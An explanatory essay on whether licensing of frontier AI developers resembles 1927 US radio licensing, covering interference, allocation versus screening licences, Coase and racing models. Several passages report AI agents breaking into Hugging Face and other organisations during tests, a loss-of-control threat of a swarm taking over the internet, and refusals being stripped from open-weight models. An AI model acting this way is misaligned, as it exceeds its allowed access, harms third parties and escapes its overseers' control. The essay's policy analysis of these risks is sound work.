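# Frontier AI Risk and Radio Interference as Grounds for Licensing

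## How radio came to be licensed, and what a frontier AI developer does

A licence is prior permission from the state, without which an activity is unlawful. In the United States every broadcaster needs one. The present system dates from a 1927 law, which Congress passed because stations were spoiling the reception of one another's signals, a problem known as interference. Some researchers, officials and company heads now want governments to license the developers of frontier models as well. These are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Radio is an obvious precedent. It too was a new technology that private firms developed before the law had adapted to it, and within a few months the federal government went from almost no control over broadcasting to deciding who might broadcast at all. Whether the precedent fits depends on what had gone wrong with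 radio by 1926, how the 1927 licence addressed it, what AI developers make, and what could go wrong with that.

### A licence that officials could not refuse, 1912 to 1926

Radio interference was a problem before broadcasting began. A US Navy report of 1899 on Marconi's wireless telegraph, quoted in *The Untold History of "Harmful Interference"* (Tenhula and Frank, 2025), described signals becoming "confused and unintelligible" at the receiving end when a third station transmitted within range of two others. In 1906 amateur and commercial operators around Boston blocked messages to President Theodore Roosevelt while he was aboard the *Mayflower* off Cape Cod. Roosevelt supported regulation, the young radio industry opposed it, and Congress let the bills of 1908 lapse without a vote.

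In 1912 the United States ratified an international radio treaty, and Congress passed a law to carry it out. The law made it an offence to run a transmitter without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. Each licence had to state the station's wavelength and hours, and the Secretary could revoke it for cause. Congress had wireless telegraphy in mind, and it did not give the Secretary the power to refuse a qualified applicant.

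For about ten years this hardly mattered, because there were more than enough frequencies for every station, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Nat. Broadcasting Co. v. U. S.*, a 1943 case about the rules for radio networks. Broadcasting to the public changed that. The Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* dates the boom from 2 November 1920, when the Pittsburgh station KDKA read out election results to the few people within range who owned receivers. By 1923 there were several hundred stations. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, assigned each station one of two frequencies, and when that failed he moved them onto 96 channels spaced 10 kilocycles (now called kilohertz) apart. He then limited the power and hours of many stations so that several could share a channel. Even so, according to the Court, by November 1925 there were almost 600 stations and 175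 applications for more, and every channel had at least one station.

Hoover did most of this without clear authority, and the courts struck it down in two steps. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co.* (1923), the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia ruled that he had to license any applicant who met the statutory requirements, even if the new station would interfere with existing ones. The Supreme Court later summarised that ruling as leaving him the power to assign frequencies.

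The second case removed that power too. Zenith, a Chicago radio manufacturer, had a licence that confined its station to Thursday nights from ten to twelve, and then only when General Electric did not want the time for its Denver station (Wilkerson, 1926). Zenith moved the station to a frequency that the United States had agreed to leave to Canada, and the government prosecuted. On 16 April 1926, in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation*, Judge Wilkerson held that the Secretary had no power to restrict a station's frequency, power or hours, and that using an unassigned frequency did not violate the 1912 law.

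The House and the Senate each passed a bill to repair the law, but Congress adjourned in early July without reconciling the two. Hoover asked the Department of Justice what powers he had left. On 8 July Acting Attorney General William Donovan answered that Hoover could not regulate frequency, power or hours of operation. *A Little Bit of Anarchy*, White's history of these months, adds that Donovan also thought Hoover had to license any station that was ready to go on the air. On 9 July Hoover gave up regulating and asked the stations to regulate themselves. Every station still held a licence, but a licence now did little more than register the station.

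### Eight months without assigned wavelengths

The Supreme Court put the number of new stations between July 1926 and 23 February 1927 at almost 200. White, who worked from newspapers and radio magazines of the time, gives 221, including 65 in Chicago. He also reports that 197 stations raised their power and 111 changed frequency over the same months, and that by the end 733 were on the air and 182 more were under construction. The Federal Radio Commission (1927), which took over regulation, reported 732 stations. It found 129 of them operating between the regular channels, where each disturbed the channels above and below as well as its own frequency. Another 41 were on or overlapping the wavelengths that belonged to Canada.

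Above all, listeners heard a whistle. Two stations on nearly the same frequency produce a steady tone in the receiver, called a heterodyne. A 1925 article in the magazine Radio Broadcast explained that listeners could not change its pitch by adjusting the controls. The magazine's *The Wages of the "Wavelength Pirate" Is Unpopularity*, written in the summer of 1926, described the programmes of stations that had jumped frequency as coming with a "continuous heterodyne whistle".

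The same article also reported that nine out of ten broadcasters had held back, and that the confusion was so far limited to one or two crowded areas. The magazine sided firmly with the established stations, so it had no reason to play the trouble down. White likewise found little change across the country in the first months. Reception worsened in the autumn and winter. When Congress reconvened in December, owners rushed to get on the air before it could shut out new stations, and 31 stations started in the last two weeks of the year. Whistles spread to the frequencies Hoover had taken most care to keep clear, some other frequencies became unintelligible, and sales of the better receivers fell because distant stations were hard or impossible to pick up.

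According to sources from the time, reception got steadily worse over about half a year, worst of all in the big cities, and neither the government nor the stations' own restraint stopped it. In 1943, seventeen years later, the Supreme Court wrote that "With everybody on the air, nobody could be heard." That is too strong as a description of the whole country for the whole period, and it comes from an opinion that upheld the licensing agency's powers.

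### What Congress did in February 1927

President Coolidge told Congress in December 1926 that broadcasting had "drifted into such chaos" that its value was at risk. The remaining dispute was over who should license stations. The House bill gave that power to the Secretary of Commerce, and the Senate bill gave it to an independent commission. A compromise became law on 23 February 1927.

The *United States Radio Act of 1927* set up a Federal Radio Commission of five members, one from each of five regions, with no more than three from the same party and none with a financial interest in radio. The commission was to decide on licences for its first year. After that, most of its powers were to pass to the Secretary of Commerce, though the commission would still handle disputes, appeals and the revocation of licences. White notes that Congress kept extending the temporary arrangement until the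 Federal Communications Commission took over in 1934.

The new licence differed from the old one in several ways that matter for the comparison with AI.

- **Refusal.** The commission was to grant a licence if doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". If it was not satisfied of that, it had to give the applicant a hearing, and it could then say no.
- **Conditions.** It could fix each station's frequency, power and hours, which the Zenith ruling had put out of Hoover's reach, and it could decide the station's location as well.
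- **Term.** A broadcasting licence ran for three years at most, and the commission could revoke it earlier, for instance for false statements in the application or for breaking the rules.
- **Ownership.** Congress provided for the use of channels "but not the ownership thereof". Before receiving a licence, each applicant had to sign away any claim to a frequency that rested on having used it before.

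Congress also directed the commission to refuse a licence to anyone whom a federal court had found guilty of monopolising radio communication. Broadcasters feared that licensing would lead to censorship, as Morrison (2009) recounts, so the law barred the commission from censoring programmes, apart from a ban on obscene, indecent or profane language.

The Federal Radio Commission first met on 15 March 1927 and initially let existing stations stay on the air. It gave them temporary permits, moved the 129 stray stations back onto regular channels, cleared the Canadian channels, and from 15 June put all existing stations on a new plan of frequencies, power and hours. But there were 732 stations and only 89 wavelengths. In a speech that April, reprinted in the commission's report, Henry Bellows, one of the commissioners, said they would have to tell some people they could broadcast and others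 that there was no room for them. He called this "a rather appalling responsibility". He said the commission could offer no hope for the present to several hundred applicants who wanted to build new stations. By White's count, the commission eventually forced 89 stations off the air, about 12 per cent of the total, and made many others share time.

### What a frontier AI developer does

A frontier AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. To set them, the developer starts with arbitrary values and trains the model to predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text. An algorithm measures the errors in its predictions and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them, repeating this process an enormous number of times. The developer then trains the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks that a person or program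 can score, so that it can follow instructions, write software or work through chemistry problems. Engineers don't program these abilities individually, so developers learn what a model can do largely by testing it after training, and they can miss things.

Training takes a great deal of compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations performed. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, for 100 days (about 8.6 million seconds). At full speed the run would total roughly 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP; at 40 per cent of full speed, it would total about 3.5 × 10^26. Few organisations can assemble and power so many chips in one place. After training, the model's weights are a file that costs next to nothing to copy. Running the model takes far less compute than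 training it, though serving millions of users still takes a lot.

The main choice in releasing a model is whether to let others download that file. In a closed release, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and people send requests over the internet. The company can log requests, refuse some of them, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, anyone may download the weights. They can then run the model on rented or privately owned chips and retrain it, including to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Someone who steals a closed model's weights is in much the same position.

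In late 2026 the best-known frontier developers are the American companies OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok). Their most capable models are mostly closed. The strongest open-weight models come mainly from Chinese companies, including Xiaomi, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. All these developers increasingly run their models as agents, which work through long tasks by themselves using a web browser, a command line or other software. This makes the models more useful but also widens the range of things that can go wrong.

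### The risks that people cite

Arguments for regulating these companies usually rest on three kinds of harm. One is misuse, where a person deliberately uses a model to help build a weapon or attack a computer system. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in "System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5" that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a developer's assessment of its own product. A thief would have the model without its safeguards, and a determined user could come close to removing them from an equally capable open-weight model.

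Loss of control is a different worry, in which a system acts in ways its developer did not authorise and the developer cannot readily stop or correct it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking ability, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. OpenAI concluded in its "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (August 2026) that a swarm of its own agents had likely carried out the attack. It had reached that conclusion on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI then contained the agents, but the people most worried about AI fear a loss of control that does not end.

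In serious accidents, nobody means any harm and the fault lies in how people built, tested or set up a system. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured security tests (Anadolu Agency, "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests", July 2026). One of the models published malicious code that ran on 15 systems. The line between an accident and a loss of control is blurry in cases like these, which began as tests. The distinction still matters to a regulator, because better test procedures might have prevented the Anthropic breaches but would not settle whether a developer can keep a more capable system under control.

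In 1927, anyone with a receiver could hear the interference that Congress wanted to reduce, there were a limited number of channels to assign, and the government could find stations and shut them down. A licensing scheme is workable if officials can tell whom to refuse and can enforce the refusal. It is legitimate if the courts and most of the people subject to it accept the reason for it. Which features of radio made licensing workable and legitimate, and does frontier AI have them?

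## Two jobs a licence can do: sharing out a scarce thing and screening a dangerous one

In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission turned away would-be broadcasters who had done nothing wrong because there was no room for them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) turns down a new drug when the maker has not shown that it is safe and effective. Both agencies are licensing, since both withhold prior permission, but they do so for different reasons. An argument for licensing a scarce thing therefore does not show that a dangerous one should be licensed.

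### Allocation and screening

*Analizando el fracaso en la regulación* (Breyer 1979), the Spanish version of a *Harvard Law Review* article, sorts nearly all regulation into seven forms, among them price setting, general safety standards and compulsory disclosure. Two of the seven cover the licences at issue here. The article condenses a book that Stephen Breyer published in 1982 as *Regulation and Its Reform*.

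He called one of them allocation under a public interest standard. It applies when there is too little of something, or too few permits, for everyone who meets the minimum qualifications, and when the regulator cannot lawfully hold an auction or a lottery. His examples include television licences, airline routes, liquor licences and the certificates of need that hospitals had to obtain. The regulator decides, in order, what exactly to hand out, what minimum to require, which qualified applicant is best, and how long the winner may keep the licence. Picking the best applicant is usually hardest, because the regulator has several criteria and no fixed way to weigh them.

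The other form is individualised screening. Some risks are too complicated or too poorly understood for a precise rule that a non-specialist could apply, so officials examine each product or person separately. Breyer's examples include pilots, doctors, food additives, prescription drugs, pesticides and nuclear plants. The regulator checks each applicant against a minimum standard and does not have to decide which applicant is best.

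With an allocation licence, the regulator chooses which of several rivals may use a scarce thing, while a screening licence is open to anyone who shows that a risky activity meets a standard. An applicant who fails screening can try to fix whatever fell short in the product or the company and apply again, but one who loses an allocation may have nothing to fix, because somebody else has the channel. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled that when two applicants want the same frequency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) cannot license one before offering the other a hearing, because a later hearing would be an empty formality. The FCC responded by hearing rival applicants together. Drug regulators need no such procedure, since two companies can both win approval for pills that treat the same disease.

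### Four licences and a toy

The economist Thomas Hazlett writes in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum* that US officials ranked competing applicants for wireless licences by a public interest standard from 1927 to 1981. For television, the FCC favoured diversity in media ownership and owners who would run their stations themselves. Breyer pointed out that a strict diversity test would have put General Motors ahead of an Albuquerque newspaper owner for a station in Detroit. The commissioners therefore weighed other factors too, and decided difficult cases by their own judgement.

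The Federal Aviation Administration issues a type certificate for an aircraft design once the manufacturer has shown that the design meets the safety requirements. The agency does not rank designs or limit the number of certificates, so certifying a new Boeing does not stop Airbus from getting its own certificate. Drug approval works the same way, as does the operating licence for a nuclear reactor. The regulations Breyer cited required reasonable assurance that a reactor was safe, a standard that leaves a good deal to judgement. Breyer added that officials who refuse a reactor should consider the harm the refusal causes, including power cuts and the dangers of burning coal instead.

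Screening also differs from ordinary safety rules, mainly in who has to prove what. Peter Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, defined it as "regulation by advance licensing". A company subject only to general standards can operate until the government tells it to change something, which is roughly how the United States treats carmakers, but an aircraft maker needs approval first. The difference matters most when there is little evidence. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which sets workplace standards, had to show a significant risk before it could tighten its limit on benzene. By contrast, the FDA can refuse a food additive just because the maker has not proved it safe. Huber thought screening was unfair to new technology and often left people worse off, but his description of how it works is sound whether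 or not he was right about its results.

The FCC also does some screening. Tom Wheeler, its chairman from 2013 to 2017, gave the example of Tickle Me Elmo, a battery-powered talking toy, in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). Because the toy gave off a weak radio signal, it had to meet FCC standards, which limited its effects but left its design to the manufacturer.

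Wheeler presented this kind of rule as an alternative to licensing, but a certificate that a maker must have before selling a device is prior permission. It does the job of a screening licence, because any number of toymakers can have one. The harm was interference, as in 1927, but the FCC could set an emissions limit low enough for millions of toys to operate without trouble. In 1927, no power limit would have given every station both a clear signal and an audience worth having. Interference therefore calls for allocation only when no tolerable standard would make room for everyone.

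### The argument of 1927

Set out as a list, the case for licensing broadcasters runs as follows.

1. Two stations on one channel, within range of the same listeners, spoil each other's signals.
2. There are fewer channels than people who want to broadcast.
3. The harm is plain to anyone with a receiver.
4. Stations left to themselves do not keep out of one another's way.
5. So the state must choose who may broadcast.

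Because stations on the same channel can interfere with each other, something has to limit how many use it, but it doesn't follow that officials have to choose the stations on merit. A lottery or an auction would also have prevented interference, and in 1959 the economist Ronald Coase made a well-known case for property rights in frequencies. The Supreme Court still reasoned in 1978 that the government had to allocate and regulate the spectrum because it was limited.

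All these methods share out a scarce thing, and none of them depends on whether a particular station is dangerous. Almost any choice of stations would have stopped the whistles, as long as it left few enough on each channel. If the commission had chosen stations at random, listeners might have got worse programmes, but they would have heard them clearly.

### The argument for AI licences

The argument for licensing frontier developers starts somewhere else. Its supporters put it in various ways, but it comes down to this.

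1. Some models could cause catastrophic harm.
2. Their developers would not bear the full cost of that harm.
3. Nobody could repair the harm afterwards.
4. So developers must get permission first.

The fullest early version of the argument is in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. Its 24 authors came from universities, research institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They were concerned with models that could, for instance, evade human control or let a non-expert make a biological weapon, though they did not think the models then in use posed risks that severe. They also worried that developers would cause excessive harm to the rest of society, which economists call an externality. They pointed out that a model can spread before anyone has dealt with its dangers. When Meta gave selected researchers access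 to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the weights on several websites within a week.

The first two premises of radio licensing do not apply to AI. AI models do not interfere with one another as radio signals do, so if two companies finish training in the same week, both models work. There is also no fixed stock of models to share out. In his Brookings essay, Wheeler noted that freely available open-source models make AI algorithms unlike the scarce airwaves, though the same is not true of the chips that run them.

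The premise that self-regulation fails carries over from radio to AI, because in both cases private actors can leave others to bear the harm, as a station did when it raised its power. The evidence was stronger for radio, where Congress had watched eight months of voluntary restraint break down. For AI, Anderljung and colleagues predicted that self-regulation would probably not be enough. Gregory Smith's *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024) pointed to the turmoil at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days while most of the directors left. That episode concerns one company's board and does not show that voluntary safety standards fail. However, containment failures at the leading companies in 2026 have since made Anderljung and colleagues' prediction look better.

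The harm from frontier AI is also less evident than radio interference was, because nobody has yet seen the harm that is meant to justify the licence. The break-in at Hugging Face was real but not catastrophic.

The AI argument is clearly stronger than the radio one only in its premise that nobody could repair the harm. Radio interference ends when the station causing it goes off the air, and the commission could issue temporary permits, see how they worked and change them. A mistake about a model that helps someone start a pandemic could not be reversed that way. But the premise is true only of the worst cases, since a company can recover from most computer attacks. That is a reason to license very few models, and Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other kinds of regulation look inadequate.

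The case for AI licensing also has an unstated premise, that officials can tell a dangerous model from an acceptable one. In 1927 any sensible division of the channels would have reduced interference, even if the commission had misjudged every applicant's merits. An AI licence given to the wrong developer achieves nothing and may give false comfort. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that the field lacked a robust and comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and Smith described the science of evaluation as in its infancy.

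Other screening agencies have also worked with poor tests. Breyer described regulators who judged food additives by giving animals large doses over short periods, although the concern was small doses in people over many years. Testing each substance cost more than half a million dollars, and officials still had to rely heavily on their own judgement.

### What people proposed in 2023

Altman made the proposal that drew the most attention. Testifying before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, he asked for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency would also enforce safety standards and could revoke licences. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar proposal that extended to data centres. Later that year Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for AI regulation that included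 licences for advanced models.

Anderljung and colleagues described two licences that a developer might need. A developer would need a deployment licence before releasing a model widely, and would get and keep it by showing that it met a set of safety standards. They compared this with the rule that companies must test drugs properly before selling them. A development licence would come earlier, because someone might steal a model before release and because companies use new models internally and test them on small groups first. Its conditions might include protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run.

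It is less common to require permission at the development stage, but there are precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may fly them, even for testing. Most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the US government, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at the research organisation RAND, proposed licensing the computing hardware as well. He suggested that a regulator could issue one licence for everything or separate ones for the data centre, the training and the release. It could also require only a release licence, but refuse it to a developer that had trained the model carelessly. In each case, he wanted the conditions to cover security, testing and monitoring after release.

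All of these are screening proposals, as far as they were spelled out. Altman's "certain scale" was a threshold for needing a licence, with no limit on how many developers could have one. None of the conditions would require an official to compare developers. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations pay for compliance, which would make little sense if the aim were to limit the number of developers. They also cited a January 2022 poll in which 52 per cent of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does for drugs.

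Wheeler's objection to Altman's plan is weaker once the two jobs are distinguished. He called a licence "an act of exclusion" and drew on his experience of spectrum licensing, where only the chosen could take part and they used their position to keep others out. Much of that exclusion came from the small number of licences. A screening licence can also keep companies out, but through the cost of passing. Huber gave the example of a pesticide that needs $20 million of tests. A manufacturer that expects to earn only $19 million from it, he wrote, will never submit it, however safe.

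### A cap on the number of developers

Suppose a government licensed frontier AI developers for safety but also capped the number of licences at five. While five or fewer companies met the safety standard, it would only be screening. If a sixth met it, officials would have to rank qualified applicants, turn away a safe one or take a licence from an existing holder. They would then be sharing out a limited number of licences, as the Federal Radio Commission did with radio frequencies.

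Breyer observed that a regulatory programme can itself create scarcity, for instance when an agency hands out licences to enter an industry. Alcohol licensing is a good example. In 1552 the English Parliament required alehouses to have licences because of the "abuses and disorders" in them, a reason for screening. Many places later limited the number of licences, although there is no physical shortage of bars, and Breyer listed liquor licences with television channels among the things that officials must allocate.

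There might be a safety reason to cap the number of AI developers, because a standard limits the risk from each developer but the public faces the combined risk from all of them. Suppose every licensed developer meets the standard but still has an independent 1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe. With n developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 3 per cent for three developers and 9.6 per cent for ten. A government that will accept no more than 5 per cent can license five developers, for a total of 4.9 per cent. It would have to refuse a sixth that was just as safe, because the total would rise to 5.9 per cent.

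The figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones, but they illustrate what a case for a cap would have to establish. The government could instead tighten the standard. If it required each developer to reduce its risk to about 0.5 per cent, it could license all ten and stay within the same 5 per cent. The FCC made room for talking toys in this way. A cap is necessary only if no achievable standard would keep the total risk within the limit when everyone who meets it is licensed. The calculation assumes that the number of developers does not affect how carefully each one works. The case for a cap is stronger if competition makes them cut corners, and weaker if having fewer developers means that they all rely on the same methods and miss the same dangers.

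A very expensive standard could have much the same effect as a cap. If only three companies could afford to comply, there would be three licences, but the law would still entitle a fourth company to one as soon as it met the standard. Under a cap, the fourth company would have to wait for a vacancy or persuade officials that it was better than a current holder. Breyer's examples of such contests are discouraging. Up to 1979 the FCC had refused to renew a television licence only twice, and the staff of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which allocated airline routes, described its choices of carrier as random.

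## One channel, two stations: rivalry

Economists call a good rivalrous when one party's use of it leaves less for others, as with a radio channel. A cap on the number of AI developers would be easier to defend if their models interfered with one another as stations on the same channel do, or if competition between developers did comparable damage.

### The whistle and the fifty-mile range

An AM station, the only kind on the air in the 1920s, sends out a radio wave called the carrier and varies its strength to match the sound in the studio. The receiver turns those changes in strength back into sound. If one station's carrier is at 1,000 kHz and another's is at 1,001 kHz, the two waves fall in and out of step 1,000 times a second. Their combined strength rises and falls at the same rate, so the receiver plays a 1 kHz tone, about two octaves above middle C.

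The pitch of this whistle depends only on the difference between the two transmitters' frequencies, so listeners could not tune it away. Stations 10 kHz apart produce a 10 kHz whistle, which is near the top of human hearing and which the loudspeakers of the time hardly reproduced. A programme also needs about 5 kHz on each side of its carrier. Both facts favoured channels 10 kHz apart. The band ran from 550 to 1,500 kHz, which gave Hoover 96 channels at that spacing, counting both ends.

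If two stations use exactly the same frequency, listeners hear the weaker programme behind the stronger one, without a whistle. The Federal Communications Commission's rules for AM stations treat reception as acceptable when the wanted signal is at least 20 times as strong as a rival on the same channel. By day, the rules protect most stations out to where their signal measures 0.5 millivolts per metre, and a new station on the same channel must keep its signal below 0.025 there.

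The 20-to-1 ratio greatly limits the area each station can serve. In open space, doubling the distance from a transmitter halves the strength of its signal. If two equally powerful stations are D miles apart, then at a point r miles from one of them on the line towards the other, the nearer signal is (D − r)/r times as strong as the farther one. That equals 20 when r = D/21. If the stations are 1,050 miles apart, a little less than the distance from New York to Miami, each serves only 50 miles towards the other. In the 950 miles between those two service areas, listeners get neither station properly.

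Real signals do not follow this simple formula exactly. The ground absorbs part of the wave, so by day signals fade faster than the formula predicts and stations can share a channel at shorter distances. After dark the upper atmosphere reflects AM signals back to earth hundreds of miles away, and interference gets much worse. But the formula still explains why raising power did so little good. If both stations raise their power equally, the ratio between their signals stays the same at every point and neither gains range. If only one raises its power, by a hundredfold, its signal becomes ten times as strong. Its range towards the other station grows from 50 miles to 350, and the other's shrinks to about 5. Each owner therefore had a reason to raise power, and a stronger one if the other had already done so. Many raised theirs once Hoover stopped regulating.

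### Coase on who harms whom

Ronald Coase, who argued for property rights in spectrum in 1959, accepted that stations interfere with each other but not that officials therefore had to choose who could broadcast. He argued that the harm was reciprocal. One station's broadcasts spoil another's reception, but a rule that silences the first station harms it and its listeners. He took the point from an English case of 1879, in which a doctor built a consulting room against a confectioner's kitchen and then complained about the noise of the machinery. The noise would have bothered nobody if the doctor had built elsewhere. Coase therefore thought it a mistake to aim for the least possible interference, and wrote that "the aim should be to maximize output" (quoted in Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2009, *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*).

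He also denied that scarcity by itself calls for government regulation. Land, labour and capital are scarce too, and prices ration them. Suppose that one station would earn $10,000 a year with a channel to itself and another would earn $7,000, while sharing it would earn them $6,000 in total. If the first station owns the channel, the second cannot offer enough to buy it. If the second owns it, the first can pay $8,000 a year for it and both are better off. Either way, the station that values the channel most uses it, and no official has to compare their programmes.

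Nobody could have made this bargain in 1926. A station that paid a rival to leave its channel had no protection against the next newcomer, because the law gave neither of them a right to sell. Coase made the same point by asking readers to imagine land on which one person could plant a crop, another could build a house over it, and a third could knock down the house to park cars (the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* reprints the passage). The result would be chaos, but he blamed the lack of property rights rather than private enterprise. He expected the state to define the rights and settle disputes, then leave the choice of users to the market.

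The rights are harder to define for radio than for land, because a signal cannot be fenced in and travels farther at night. Regulators, broadcasters and academic experts thought defining them was impossible, and Congress did not let the FCC hold auctions until the 1990s. Hazlett and colleagues report that the commission sold 27,484 wireless licences in 73 auctions from 1994 to 2008, for $52.6 billion. The auctions proved that prices could be used to choose among applicants, but they did not test all of Coase's proposal, because officials still decide how much spectrum to sell and for what uses.

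### Two faultless operators

Harm from rivalry differs from other kinds of harm because one operator's presence damages what another does even when both do everything right.

If two radio stations broadcast on the same channel in the same city, nobody can listen to either, even if both have perfect equipment, exact frequencies and excellent programmes. Neither has done anything that an inspector could correct. The harm comes from their operating together, so the only remedy is to move one of them, silence it, or divide the hours between them.

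Two AI models can operate at the same time without interfering with each other, unlike two radio stations on the same channel. Suppose that two companies have each built a model that follows its developer's instructions, refuses to help with weapons, and runs on servers that nobody can break into. A person who asks one of them a question gets the same answer whether or not the other exists. The second company may take customers from the first, but the law does not count losing customers to a competitor as harm. Even copies of the same model are not rivalrous, although the chips that run them are. Copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, and after an open-weight release the ten-thousandth download works as well as the first.

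When AI causes harm, the cause is usually a defect in one system or somebody's misuse of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes this view in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that whether anyone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

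Amodei has a commercial interest in the idea that careful companies build safe models, and not everyone accepts that idea. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi agrees that carelessness makes the risks worse but finds no explanation of why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build the technology safely. If the sceptics are right, no developer of the most powerful systems is faultless at present, and perhaps none can be. That would be a reason to refuse all of them licences until one could show otherwise, but not a reason to choose among them.

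The test has exceptions. Two trading programs that each work sensibly alone can drive a price down by reacting to each other's sales, and agents from different companies could interfere with one another in other ways as more of them use the same websites and markets. But a rule about how agents behave, such as a limit on trading speed, would usually deal with this without reducing the number of developers.

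Coase's point about reciprocity, as distinct from rivalry, does carry over to AI. Blocking a model harms the people it would have helped, and officials who ignored that harm would make the mistake he attributed to radio regulators. His remedy, bargaining, is harder to apply. Two stations can bargain over a channel because both are present and each knows roughly what it stands to lose, but a dangerous model might harm billions of people, and no developer could negotiate with them.

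### Racing

The strongest argument for treating AI developers like rival stations is that they compete. Suppose two companies each plan eight weeks of safety testing, and one releases after four. The other risks losing customers, staff and investors if it keeps to eight, so it cuts its own testing too, and the public bears the extra risk. The first company's haste is therefore an externality, and some of the harm comes through the second company's product. The radio stations that raised their power in 1926 were in a similar position.

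Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

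Start with the version in which no team knows how able it or anyone else is. If all n teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount δ makes its own victory less safe, which costs it δ/n on average. It also raises its chance of winning by δ/μ, and winning is worth es more to it than losing. Cutting stops paying when the two effects balance, at

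s = μ/(ne),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. It is higher when μ is large, because differences in ability then decide the race and cutting corners gains little.

In another version, every team knows every other team's ability. A leader whose ability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ chooses safety s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose more, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut safety and overtake it. The table gives the average chance of disaster for μ = 1.

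| Teams | Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster if no team knows any ability | Chance of disaster if all teams know all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 61% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% |

Disaster becomes more likely as more teams compete and, more surprisingly, as teams learn more about each other's progress. A team that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay in front. Rules that make developers publish how capable their unreleased models are could therefore increase the risk, although rules that make them publish their safety measures need not.

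None of these percentages estimates a real quantity. The model assumes a single race with a single winner, while actual companies release one system after another and several stay near the front. It also assumes that safety always slows developers down. It still shows that racing can push developers below the safety level they would all prefer, even when each understands the danger.

There is some evidence that developers feel this pressure, though much of it comes from the developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei warned that commercial incentives could drive "a race to the bottom". He called for slower growth in capabilities because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because he was alarmed by the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. He thought that within 6 to 12 months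 a more capable swarm with similar flaws might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed the idea within hours, according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*.

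Two months later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called this "very substantial" given that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the model's terms, Δ is small, which leaves a leader the least room for safety. The announcement is also evidence against the bleakest reading of the model, because Anthropic slowed down without any guarantee that its rivals would.

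Amodei argues that a "race to the top" leads other companies to copy safety practices that help Anthropic recruit staff. He admits that being the leading company strengthens this effect but also speeds up the whole field. thezvi thinks this is a poor trade, since Anthropic's pursuit of the lead pushes others to race too. Nobody has measured whether the spread of safety practices outweighs the added speed.

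### The lowest dike

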